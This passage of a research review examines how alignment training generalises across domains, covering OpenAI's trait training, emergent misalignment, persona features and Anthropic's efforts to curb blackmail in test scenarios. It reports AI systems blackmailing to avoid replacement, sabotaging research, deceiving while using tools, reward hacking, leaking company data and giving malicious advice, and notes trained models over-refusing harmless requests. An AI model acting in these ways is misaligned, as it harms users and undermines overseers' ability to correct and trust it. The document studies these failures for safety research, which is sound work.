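The medical developer can't use these thresholds to decide how many chats to write. The rewriting model's prompt contains the rule, and the regression model's prompt contains examples that point to the answer. A user's question about a supplement neither asks for candour nor gives examples of it, so the model has to supply the value from its training. The thresholds are more relevant to a model that receives a written principle in its instructions. Training on hundreds of different written principles might well teach a model to follow a new one, but that is different from teaching it to be candid when nobody mentions candour.

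Each rewriting problem also has exactly one right answer, so a model that has learned the wrong rule will soon get some answers wrong. But a candid reply can be worded in many acceptable ways, so a model could score above some threshold for candour while still following the wrong rule.

Each rewriting example has only one rule to apply, but values can conflict. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the fifteen traits in OpenAI's experiment and handle a conflict between any two. There are 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. A chat that involves only honesty doesn't show the model what to do when honesty would hurt the user, and a thousand more single-trait chats wouldn't show it how to resolve any of these conflicts.

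A model could also need far fewer demonstrations than the thresholds suggest. A pretrained model can usually describe honest behaviour before fine-tuning, so the chats may only have to make it act on a value it already represents. Kopiczko and colleagues' results fit this, though their models were learning to reason rather than to hold a value. But a pretrained model also represents rival rules, and a few hundred chats may be enough to make it act on one of those instead.

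To measure the trade-off, the developer could train three models on 1,000 examples each: one would see 10 situations 100 times each, another 100 situations 10 times each, and the third 1,000 situations once each. Running the comparison once within medicine and once across several domains would separate the effect of the number of situations from the effect of their range. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) uses two controls that would help here: extra training on the more varied set, so that each task gets equal practice, and removal of the training tasks most similar to the test. The developer should also run the coding test at several points in training, because Gibson and colleagues' models could handle new chains at one point and fail on them later.

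## Whether training a value in some domains changes behaviour in others

The small models that rewrote strings needed to train on hundreds of rules before they could handle a new one, but a value may carry over to new domains after much less varied training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for good behaviour in health conversations only, it also cheated less on coding tasks. Researchers had already seen bad behaviour spread in 2025, when a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Both results are relevant to whether a model that learns to admit doubt about medicine will also admit that its own code has failed.

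### How OpenAI trained for good behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write each training conversation from a description of one of their fifteen traits and one of their twelve domains. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. The researchers steered the generator towards difficult situations, with conflicting interests or uncertain facts, in which neither generic helpfulness nor a refusal would do. In one example, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer retracts the claim plainly, invents no new citations and explains what the evidence does support. Each conversation came with criteria like these for judging the model's answer.

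The conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and a standard mixture made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the model trained on the conversations scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The researchers also ran 53 evaluations from outside the trait dataset. These covered deception, cheating to earn reward, safety, and health advice. The trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations after correcting for multiple tests. The model did significantly worse on 3.

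A model might score better only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check this, the researchers looked at the 16 evaluations that use real usage data from OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but its average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real prompts may leave less room for improvement, so the difference doesn't prove that the model recognised the tests. Still, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

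The trained model also refused more often on the alignment evaluations, in 23.9% of cases compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on prompts that both had answered. The trained model did better on 19 of the 20 evaluations, and its average gain across all 20 was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain averaged 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured the trained traits themselves and 0.06 on the other 13. Among those 13, there was almost no gain on the test of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, or on the test of deception in written reasoning. Refusals therefore do not explain the whole improvement, but they may explain much of it on some tests.

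In a test that tempts a model to deceive while using tools, the share of runs with misbehaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8% after training. The researchers had not trained for good behaviour with tools, so this partial improvement is evidence that the training carried over to a new format. But the model still misbehaved in about two-thirds of runs, so it had not reliably learned the principle.

### What the model learned from the reward

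The main training set included health and science conversations, so gains on health tests might have come from practice on similar questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model without conversations from those two domains. It still improved on evaluations of health and mental health, including some with criteria written by doctors.

They then tried the opposite and filled the 5% with health conversations only. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen of the gains and one loss were significant, and the average gain was 11.3 points. For example, the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On a general test of misalignment, the rise from 0.840 to 0.877 could easily be due to chance.

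A third control kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded answers for being helpful and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model with the original reward improved significantly on seven. Both models were trained on the same situations, so the difference must come from what the reward strengthened. Varied conversations evidently do little by themselves to teach good behaviour.

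This last result concerns reinforcement learning, whereas in fine-tuning on demonstrations the answers in the data take the place of the reward. The equivalent control for the medical developer would keep the users' 1,000 questions and replace the candid answers with merely helpful ones. If the model still became just as candid about its code, the admissions in the chats could not be the reason for that candour.

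### What the health result leaves open about variety

Training on one domain was enough for broad transfer in this experiment, but that doesn't show variety is unnecessary. The health conversations were only 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the model had already learned from a vast range of text. Health conversations also vary greatly, since a frightened patient, a disputed trial and a user who wants to stop a medication on their own all call for different answers.

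Jagadeesh and colleagues also do not say how many of the fifteen traits the health data covered. They describe it as similar to their typical health data, with rewards for beneficial behaviour. If it covered all fifteen, the model was trained on fifteen kinds of good behaviour in one domain, and the variety of traits may have made up for the narrow topic. If it covered only a few, the good behaviour spread to new traits as well as new domains, which would be more surprising. In either case, the medical developer's 1,000 chats are narrower, because they teach a single kind of candour.

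The study also never varied the number of domains while holding the amount of data fixed. The average gains of 9.1 and 11.3 points come from different sets of evaluations, so they don't show that health data worked better than data from twelve domains. To find out what extra domains contribute, researchers would need to train separate models on one, three, six and twelve domains, keeping the number of conversations, the traits and the tests the same.

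Such an experiment should also try more than one domain, because health may not be typical. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention in their blog post that OpenAI's models trained on a lot of health data did especially well on alignment tests, and that this transfer from health partly inspired the study. They therefore did not pick health at random, and law or music might have produced less transfer. Health conversations may be unusually good training because they often combine uncertainty with serious consequences for the user. Anthropic's chats about ethical dilemmas, whose effects also carried over to quite different tests, may have a similar advantage.

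### Harmful training afterwards

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour would survive training in the opposite direction. They took one model that had gone through the trait training and another that had gone through no reinforcement learning, fine-tuned both to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, and measured how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
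|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning taught both models to give much worse health advice. Outside health, the model with trait training deteriorated far less than the other.

The researchers caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the traits. Any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, whatever it rewards. The right comparison would have been their usual baseline, which had the same amount of reinforcement learning on standard data.

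### Bad behaviour that spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers, in which the answers contained security holes that the users had not asked for. Afterwards, the model expressed a desire to harm people and gave malicious advice on subjects other than code.

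Two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code with an educational purpose, did not have this effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the secure set shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure one, so the requests differ as well as the answers. The educational set is more informative because the assistant writes the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asks for it in order to teach. The outcome therefore depended on the request as well as the code.

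Betley and colleagues also found that, with the amount of training held fixed, models that saw fewer distinct examples of insecure code became less misaligned. Varied examples apparently helped the bad behaviour generalise, as developers hope they will with good behaviour.

The number of examples does not always matter much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) analyses the methods that AI agents devised to correct failures in models. For seven kinds of failure, the size of the training set had almost no relation to how well a method worked, with rank correlations between −0.12 and +0.11. The agents chose the sizes themselves and also varied other things, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the number of examples.

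Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained separate models on correct and incorrect answers. In every field, training on incorrect answers caused broad misalignment and training on correct answers did not. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

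The fields were narrow, but each contained thousands of different questions. Like OpenAI's health result, these experiments therefore support the limited conclusion that a behaviour can spread from one domain to others when the examples within it vary.

The proportion of bad examples mattered too. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it didn't appear until 75% were wrong. But counting bad examples is a crude measure. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates the influence of individual examples and concludes that sorting them into benign and malign is too simple.

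### Good advice as a remedy

Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect. They took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps with four examples each, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on secure code instead worked slightly better, leaving 0.1% of answers misaligned.

However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on health advice had stopped the misbehaviour from spreading, but had not fully removed the tendency to write insecure code that started it. A developer who tested the two models only on general questions would have thought them almost equally well repaired.

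Rapid recovery from misalignment may also be partly an artefact. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Varying the topic would not remove this confound. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

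### The idea that training selects a character

Training on insecure code may affect what a model says about robbing banks because the same kind of person might do both. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of how training generalises. To predict text, a language model must learn to represent the people and characters who produce it, from politicians to villains in novels. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. In this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond in that way, and training makes the Assistant more like that character.

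A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest programmer rather than a saboteur. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves a certain kind of security hole in 1% of tasks, while a saboteur does so in 50%. By Bayes' rule, each insecure answer multiplies the odds in favour of the saboteur by 50. After two such answers, the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the Assistant is a saboteur.

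Now suppose the user asks for insecure code to show to a class. An honest programmer and a saboteur would both supply it, so the answer barely changes the odds of one over the other. This would explain why the educational examples were harmless. Fine-tuning does not actually carry out this calculation, and the two characters are not the only candidates. A careless programmer would also leave security holes, so we need a further assumption to explain why the model's answers turn hostile rather than sloppy.

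In the medical chats, too, an honest assistant would admit that the evidence for a treatment is thin, but so would a doctor whose main concern is to avoid being sued. The two would behave differently after a program crashes, because the second has a reason to hide the failure. If the hypothesis is right, adding chats about more treatments would do little to distinguish them. The developer would do better to add situations in which honesty puts the assistant at a disadvantage.

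The hypothesis also changes which rule that fits the demonstrations might be simplest. A rule that lists when to admit doubt may be long and complicated, but "behave like an honest person" could be simple for a model that has read about many honest people. That would help to explain why training a value in one domain can be enough to change behaviour in others.

### Evidence from inside the models

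Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea or style. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary text from GPT-4o's initial training, compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice, and tested those that had become more active.

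Wang and colleagues call one feature the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects behaviour. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a proportion too low to produce any misaligned answers on the test.

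Reinforcement learning produced similar results. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, it became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward contains much less information than a full written answer. The researchers suggest that the model could learn broad misalignment from so little information because it already had a representation of misalignment.

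Other models have comparable features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They also found that related content was not enough to cause misalignment, and that the structure or phrasing of the responses was also important.

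### How much do good behaviours go together?

If one character governed behaviour everywhere, models that do well on one test of alignment would tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the models rank in the same order on both. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relation is probably not due to chance.

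The average correlation of 0.107 is also very weak. Its square is about 0.01, so a typical evaluation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the rankings on another. Some of the correlation reflects general ability, since the average fell to 0.063 after the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming. The models also span several generations from one developer, OpenAI, so improvements in its safety training could have raised many scores together even if those scores had no trait in common.

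A low correlation means that a developer can't assume a model that improves on one test of honesty has improved on all of them. The trained model's three significant losses also support this conclusion. But a low correlation does not refute the hypothesis, because many tests are noisy and the models may have very similar characters.

### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data explains emergent misalignment better than a change of character does. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each test prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged answers over groups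 of up to 20 prompts, so distance probably predicts single answers less well.

They also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as code containing the same advice, and insecure code as a conversation about how to program. Across the datasets, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format. Because the test questions were conversational, this result fits the view that similarity between the training data and the test questions matters.

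Another experiment compared the fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, misbehaviour clearly declined with distance. In the prompted models, the correlation between misbehaviour and distance averaged close to zero, and Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not produce a general evil character. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one prompted model to +0.69 in another, so the comparison shows less about prompted characters than the average suggests.

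Similarity and character may each explain a different part of the effect. Similarity helps predict which prompts will bring out the misbehaviour, but it does not by itself explain why training on faulty code should lead to malice instead of just more faulty code. The character hypothesis offers a reason for that.

Both accounts could also be true if a character appears more readily in some contexts than in others. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary examples of good behaviour. The model seemed aligned on standard tests at every proportion they tried, but it misbehaved when its instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often when the training data contained more insecure code. The good examples had apparently taught it where to behave well. Training on medical chats could similarly produce an assistant that is honest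 in conversation but not in a code repository.

Researchers have proposed several other explanations:

- Fine-tuning may wear away earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found just as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.
- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a theory in which strengthening one feature also strengthens others that lie close to it inside the model. In another theory it discusses, the model follows instructions more readily and perceives the user as having hostile intent.
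- *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. The persona selection model makes no prediction about this, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes.

### Topics and tasks

Most of these experiments changed the domain and the task at the same time. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately, combining three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). For each of the 12 combinations, they fine-tuned a model on harmful answers and tested it on all 12.

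Misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. A model that had learned to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write a misleading summary. However, misalignment passed easily between two tasks, advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The researchers found the same pattern with artificial data, where they could control exactly how similar the topics and tasks were.

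Part of the difference comes from the prompts. A question about a risky investment leaves a lot of room for a harmful but coherent answer, while a request to summarise a passage about mathematics leaves little. A low rate of misbehaviour on summaries may therefore reflect a lack of opportunity.

In all 1,000 medical chats, the assistant answers a question, whereas in the coding test the model has to do some work and report on it. If good behaviour spreads in the same way as bad, chats about law and finance would help less than examples in which the assistant summarises a document, checks a calculation or reports on its own work.

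It is uncertain whether good behaviour spreads that way. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good answers, almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. OpenAI's training on health conversations also improved behaviour on coding tasks, even though the two differ in both topic and task. But Askin and colleagues were restoring behaviour their models had shown before, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a different model. A developer could settle the question for candour by using the same grid of topics and tasks, rewarding honest admissions in one combination at a time, and comparing each model with a baseline on all the others.

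## Demonstrations with and without the reasons for them

The medical developer could also vary whether the assistant's answers include reasons. In the 1,000 chats, the assistant could say only that the evidence does not settle the question, or it could add that the user is about to pay for the treatment and can't choose well without knowing how weak the evidence is. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared demonstrations that differed in roughly this way and concluded that the reasons matter more than the actions. The improvements they measured were large, but their comparisons changed other things along with the reasons.

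### Where the misbehaviour came from

The team wanted to correct a failure seen in the original blackmail test, where Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Either Anthropic's later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it came from the initial training on web text and the safety training had failed to remove it.

To test whether the rewards in later training had encouraged blackmail, the researchers ran a reduced version of that training on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. It should have risen if the rewards were responsible, so the researchers mostly blame a gap in the safety training. But the reduced version focused on alignment data, so it is weaker evidence about the rewards for coding and other tasks.

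Another experiment suggests what a model falls back on when its safety training doesn't generalise. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the scenario named the AI Claude, and much more often when it used another name. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character, so under another name the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in general.

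### Demonstrations that closely resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. They then sampled responses and used a language model to keep those in which the assistant did not use the unethical method. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Its average misalignment rate on three honeypots fell from 22% to 15%.

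Every demonstration showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test, yet about two-thirds of the misbehaviour remained. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores answers during Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers think this model's scores poorly reflected how an AI should behave in such situations.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on artificial records of tool use raised the rate at which it leaked company data from 4.6% to about 24%, and that filtering the records for bad actions made no meaningful difference. A model learns from everything in a response, including how the assistant describes its goals and which options it considers, so two responses that end in the same action can teach different things.

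Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried to improve the rest of the response. When sampling new answers, they added guidance to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to humans even when it objected to a rule. They deleted this guidance before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without it. They again kept only responses in which the assistant left the bait alone.

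This training reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and increasing the data from 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The researchers published an excerpt from each kind of response. In the response generated without added instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats mostly weighs safety against speed, then says it will not sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In the response generated with added instructions, an AI that protects donor materials lists its ethical obligations, notes that changing the performance data would falsify records, and decides to say through proper channels that the measure of its performance is unfair.

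### Advice to people who face a dilemma

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore looked for training data that differed from the test. In the set that worked best, which they call "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The assistant has no goal of its own to protect and no opportunity to take a harmful action. An invented example shows how they produced these chats in six steps:

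1. The process starts by dividing Anthropic's constitution into sections, so that different chats deal with different parts. One section might concern respect for human checks on important actions.
2. Claude invents a scenario in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by getting round such a check. Suppose a payroll manager finds an error that will underpay 40 employees on Friday. Any correction needs a colleague's approval, but the colleague is away and the manager knows his password.
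3. Claude drafts the system prompt and the user's message. The manager might begin by giving her name and job title and then set out the dilemma in tidy paragraphs.
4. Claude reviews the draft, using guidance that real users seldom introduce themselves or explain so much. The new message might be: "Payroll goes Friday and 40 people will be short. Marcus has to approve the fix but he's away. I have his login, can I just use it?"
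5. Claude writes a first response, with added instructions that encourage it to follow the constitution. It might tell the manager not to use the login because that would break company policy.
6. Claude reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section as closely as possible. The new answer might explain that a second approval catches mistakes the first person has missed, and that using the login would create a record of a check that never took place. It might also suggest asking Marcus's manager for emergency approval or paying the difference separately.

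In a real chat that the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to expand the defensive actions that software may take without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It asks what caused an earlier automated shutdown and suggests letting software act without approval only when the action is minor and easy to reverse.

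The table compares the results of fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on the different datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, selected for the right action (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses sampled with added instructions (29 million tokens) | 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
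| Advice, all six steps (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice without step 4, the rewriting of prompts | 2% |
| Advice without step 6, the rewriting of responses | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like scenarios.

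Skipping the prompt rewriting made little difference, and the rise from 1% to 2% was within the margin of error. Skipping the response rewriting removed nearly all the benefit. These experiments used fine-tuning, but the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning with the same prompts and suitable rewards.

### Tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety more directly. They started with reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into answering one. The topics varied, but nearly all the tasks were simple chats with a short system prompt or none. They added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of the tasks. They left the user's request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

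Adding these tasks to the simple ones made the honeypot scores improve faster during training, by a small but significant amount. The new tasks still had a human user and required no tool use, so the model was not simply practising something close to the test.

One explanation is that varied examples rule out rival rules. If no safety example includes tools, a model can learn the rule "behave well only when the prompt lists no tools." Safety examples that list tools contradict that rule, even if the model never uses the tools. The medical developer could easily do the same by adding a list of tools to some of the 1,000 chats.

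The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it is unclear which helped. Some of the new system prompts also described circumstances in which the harmful request would seem acceptable, which made the tasks harder as well as more varied. The reported gain is in how fast the model improved, and the model trained on simple tasks might have caught up with more training.

### Documents and stories about good conduct

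If a model misbehaves because of what it has read about AIs, a developer can train it on different text about them. Kutasov and colleagues used a base model, one that has had only the initial training on text, to write stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution. Training another base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats significantly reduced its misalignment rate compared with training on the chats alone. The stories were not written to resemble the honeypots.

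The researchers then produced a much larger set of documents about the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided these into several thousand subtypes. It wrote several documents for each subtype, then revised and scored them. Some criticised the constitution or discussed it neutrally. Documents that resembled ordinary web pages taught the model more and reduced misalignment more than documents that simply described how Claude behaves.

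Documents also taught the constitution better than chats did. The researchers turned each set of documents into chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the same information. The models trained on documents recalled more of that information and made up fewer details. The researchers suspect that chats can teach a model that the assistant makes up answers on this topic, whereas a model is used to learning facts from documents. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

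About 12,000 further stories described the inner life of an AI character, including how it set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The best combination of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is not comparable with the 1% achieved by the advice data, because it covers only the blackmail test and the models started from a different point.

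The blackmail rate kept falling as the researchers expanded the document set to about 350 million tokens. They don't know which feature of the stories helped, and accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

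Other teams have had mixed results with documents. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution. Immediately after this training, its blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points lower than that of a model trained only on ordinary text, and after two further rounds of fine-tuning it was still 17.5 points lower. The model also did better at first on tests that put it under pressure or made values conflict, but this benefit disappeared after the first round of fine-tuning.

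OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, including explanations of why the AI rejected the alternative. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, this model did better than one trained on documents about misbehaving AIs. On realistic tests with tools, the two did about equally well, and neither differed significantly from a model that had read no such documents.

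Blackmail was a partial exception. Both sets of documents reduced it, though the documents about aligned AIs reduced it more. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment makes the topic more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the documents described fictional AIs in general, not a particular character that later training would reinforce, and OpenAI left out safety training.

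### Reinforcement learning after the documents

Training on documents is of little use to a developer if later training erases its effect. Kutasov and colleagues compared four versions of a small Claude model. One trained on generic chats and agent tasks, and another trained on the constitution documents first. The other two trained on the documents and then on carefully written chats, which were about avoiding harm for one model and about the model's own values for the other. All four then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour.

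The versions that started with better behaviour stayed ahead throughout, on both the honeypots and the wider assessment. This is encouraging, but the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. Rewarding the model for hiding failures or pleasing users whatever the consequences would have been a much harder test of the effect.

If a model's training tasks encourage reward hacking, in which the model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading, the researchers do not expect their methods to prevent it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that document training does not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

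### Did the reasons make the difference?

In the payroll example, the final rewrite explains the purpose of the second approval and also offers the manager two honest ways to get her staff paid. If training on such answers improves a model's conduct, either change could be the cause, and so could a change in length or tone. Kutasov and colleagues' actual rewriting step has the same problem, because Claude had to bring the whole response into line with the constitution rather than only add reasons.

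The fall from 15% to 3% is also hard to interpret, because the demonstrated actions probably changed along with the reasons given for them. In a shorter article about the work, Kutasov and colleagues describe the better responses as rewritten versions that include deliberation about values. According to their full account, they sampled new responses under added instructions, which also told the model to be transparent and to speak out against unjust rules. The judge checked only that the assistant had not done what the scenario tempted it to do, so an assistant could pass either by reporting a problem openly or by ignoring it. Dataset size does not explain the difference, because the researchers found similar results after cutting each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

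The advice data count against the idea that any reasons will do. An adviser nearly always explains its advice, and the instructions in step 5 already encouraged Claude to follow the constitution, so the responses must have contained many reasons before the final rewrite. Yet training on those earlier responses lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 19%. The rewrite therefore did more than add explanations. It may have supplied reasons that fitted the constitution better, or better advice.

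The reasons in these experiments are explanations that the user can read. In all the datasets, the researchers turned off extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, so the experiments do not show what happens when a developer trains on such reasoning.

Sample answers from the blackmail test show a change in how the models weighed their options. A typical model that chose blackmail called it "an ethical gray area" but put its assigned goal of serving American interests first. After training on the advice data, a model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulation and accepted being replaced as a legitimate company decision. Both models mentioned ethics, so a habit of mentioning it cannot explain the difference. The training may have changed which considerations the model put first, or taught it to work through the alternatives before acting. A developer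 could investigate this by making the model act without writing anything beforehand. If the misalignment rate then rose sharply, the good behaviour would depend on the written deliberation.

It is also unclear how much of the 28-fold saving came from variety. The test-like scenarios all share one plot, while the advice chats cover many kinds of problem. But the advice also went through the final rewrite, and Kutasov and colleagues describe no such step for the test-like responses. None of their experiments varied the diversity of the demonstrations while holding number and quality constant.

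The advice also resembled the test more in substance than in format. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asking for relevant principles from the constitution. The question about the power grid also concerns whether an automated system should act without human approval. The model had to apply what it learned in a new format and from a new position, but it had already seen many examples of respect for human oversight.

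In the medical case, the developer could write three versions of the same 1,000 chats, all with the same admission of uncertainty. The first would add nothing, the second would explain why the user needs to know, and the third would explain how clinical trials work, at the same length as the second. If only the second version made the model more candid about its code, the improvement could not be due to length or general helpfulness. Repeating the comparison with 10 situations and with 1,000 would show whether reasons reduce the need for variety.

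### Experiments that come closer to isolating reasons

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether well-written training data would help even without content about values. They turned to Anthropic's method after training on refusals of harmful requests had generalised poorly to new kinds of attack. They used nearly the same process to generate two sets of about 18,000 advice chats and stories, one based on Anthropic's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that did not discuss values.

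They trained a small add-on to an open model on each set, then subtracted the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on to remove what the two had in common, such as format and style. With Qwen3.5-4B, the constitution add-on and the add-on left after subtraction each almost eliminated leaking in an agentic misalignment test, so shared features like format and style do not explain the improvement in this model. The effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in three other model families. The add-on left after subtraction also made Qwen refuse more harmless requests, so some of the benefit may have come from general caution.

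The constitution set contained good actions as well as the reasons for them, so this comparison does not separate the two. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come a little closer to doing so. They took one set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, and had a large model revise the answers according to four constitutions. Three followed major ethical theories, which judge actions by consequences, duties or virtues, and the fourth made the AI subordinate to humans.

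After fine-tuning on these answers, versions of a 7-billion-parameter model tended to endorse statements that fitted their constitution. The one trained on consequentialist answers, for example, agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about duty. The tendency appeared even when all the safety examples concerned a single kind of harm. Since every constitution led to refusals of harmful requests, the models probably learned these outlooks largely from the reasons in the answers. But the test measured which statements a model endorsed, not how it acted, and the researchers trained no model on refusals without reasons.

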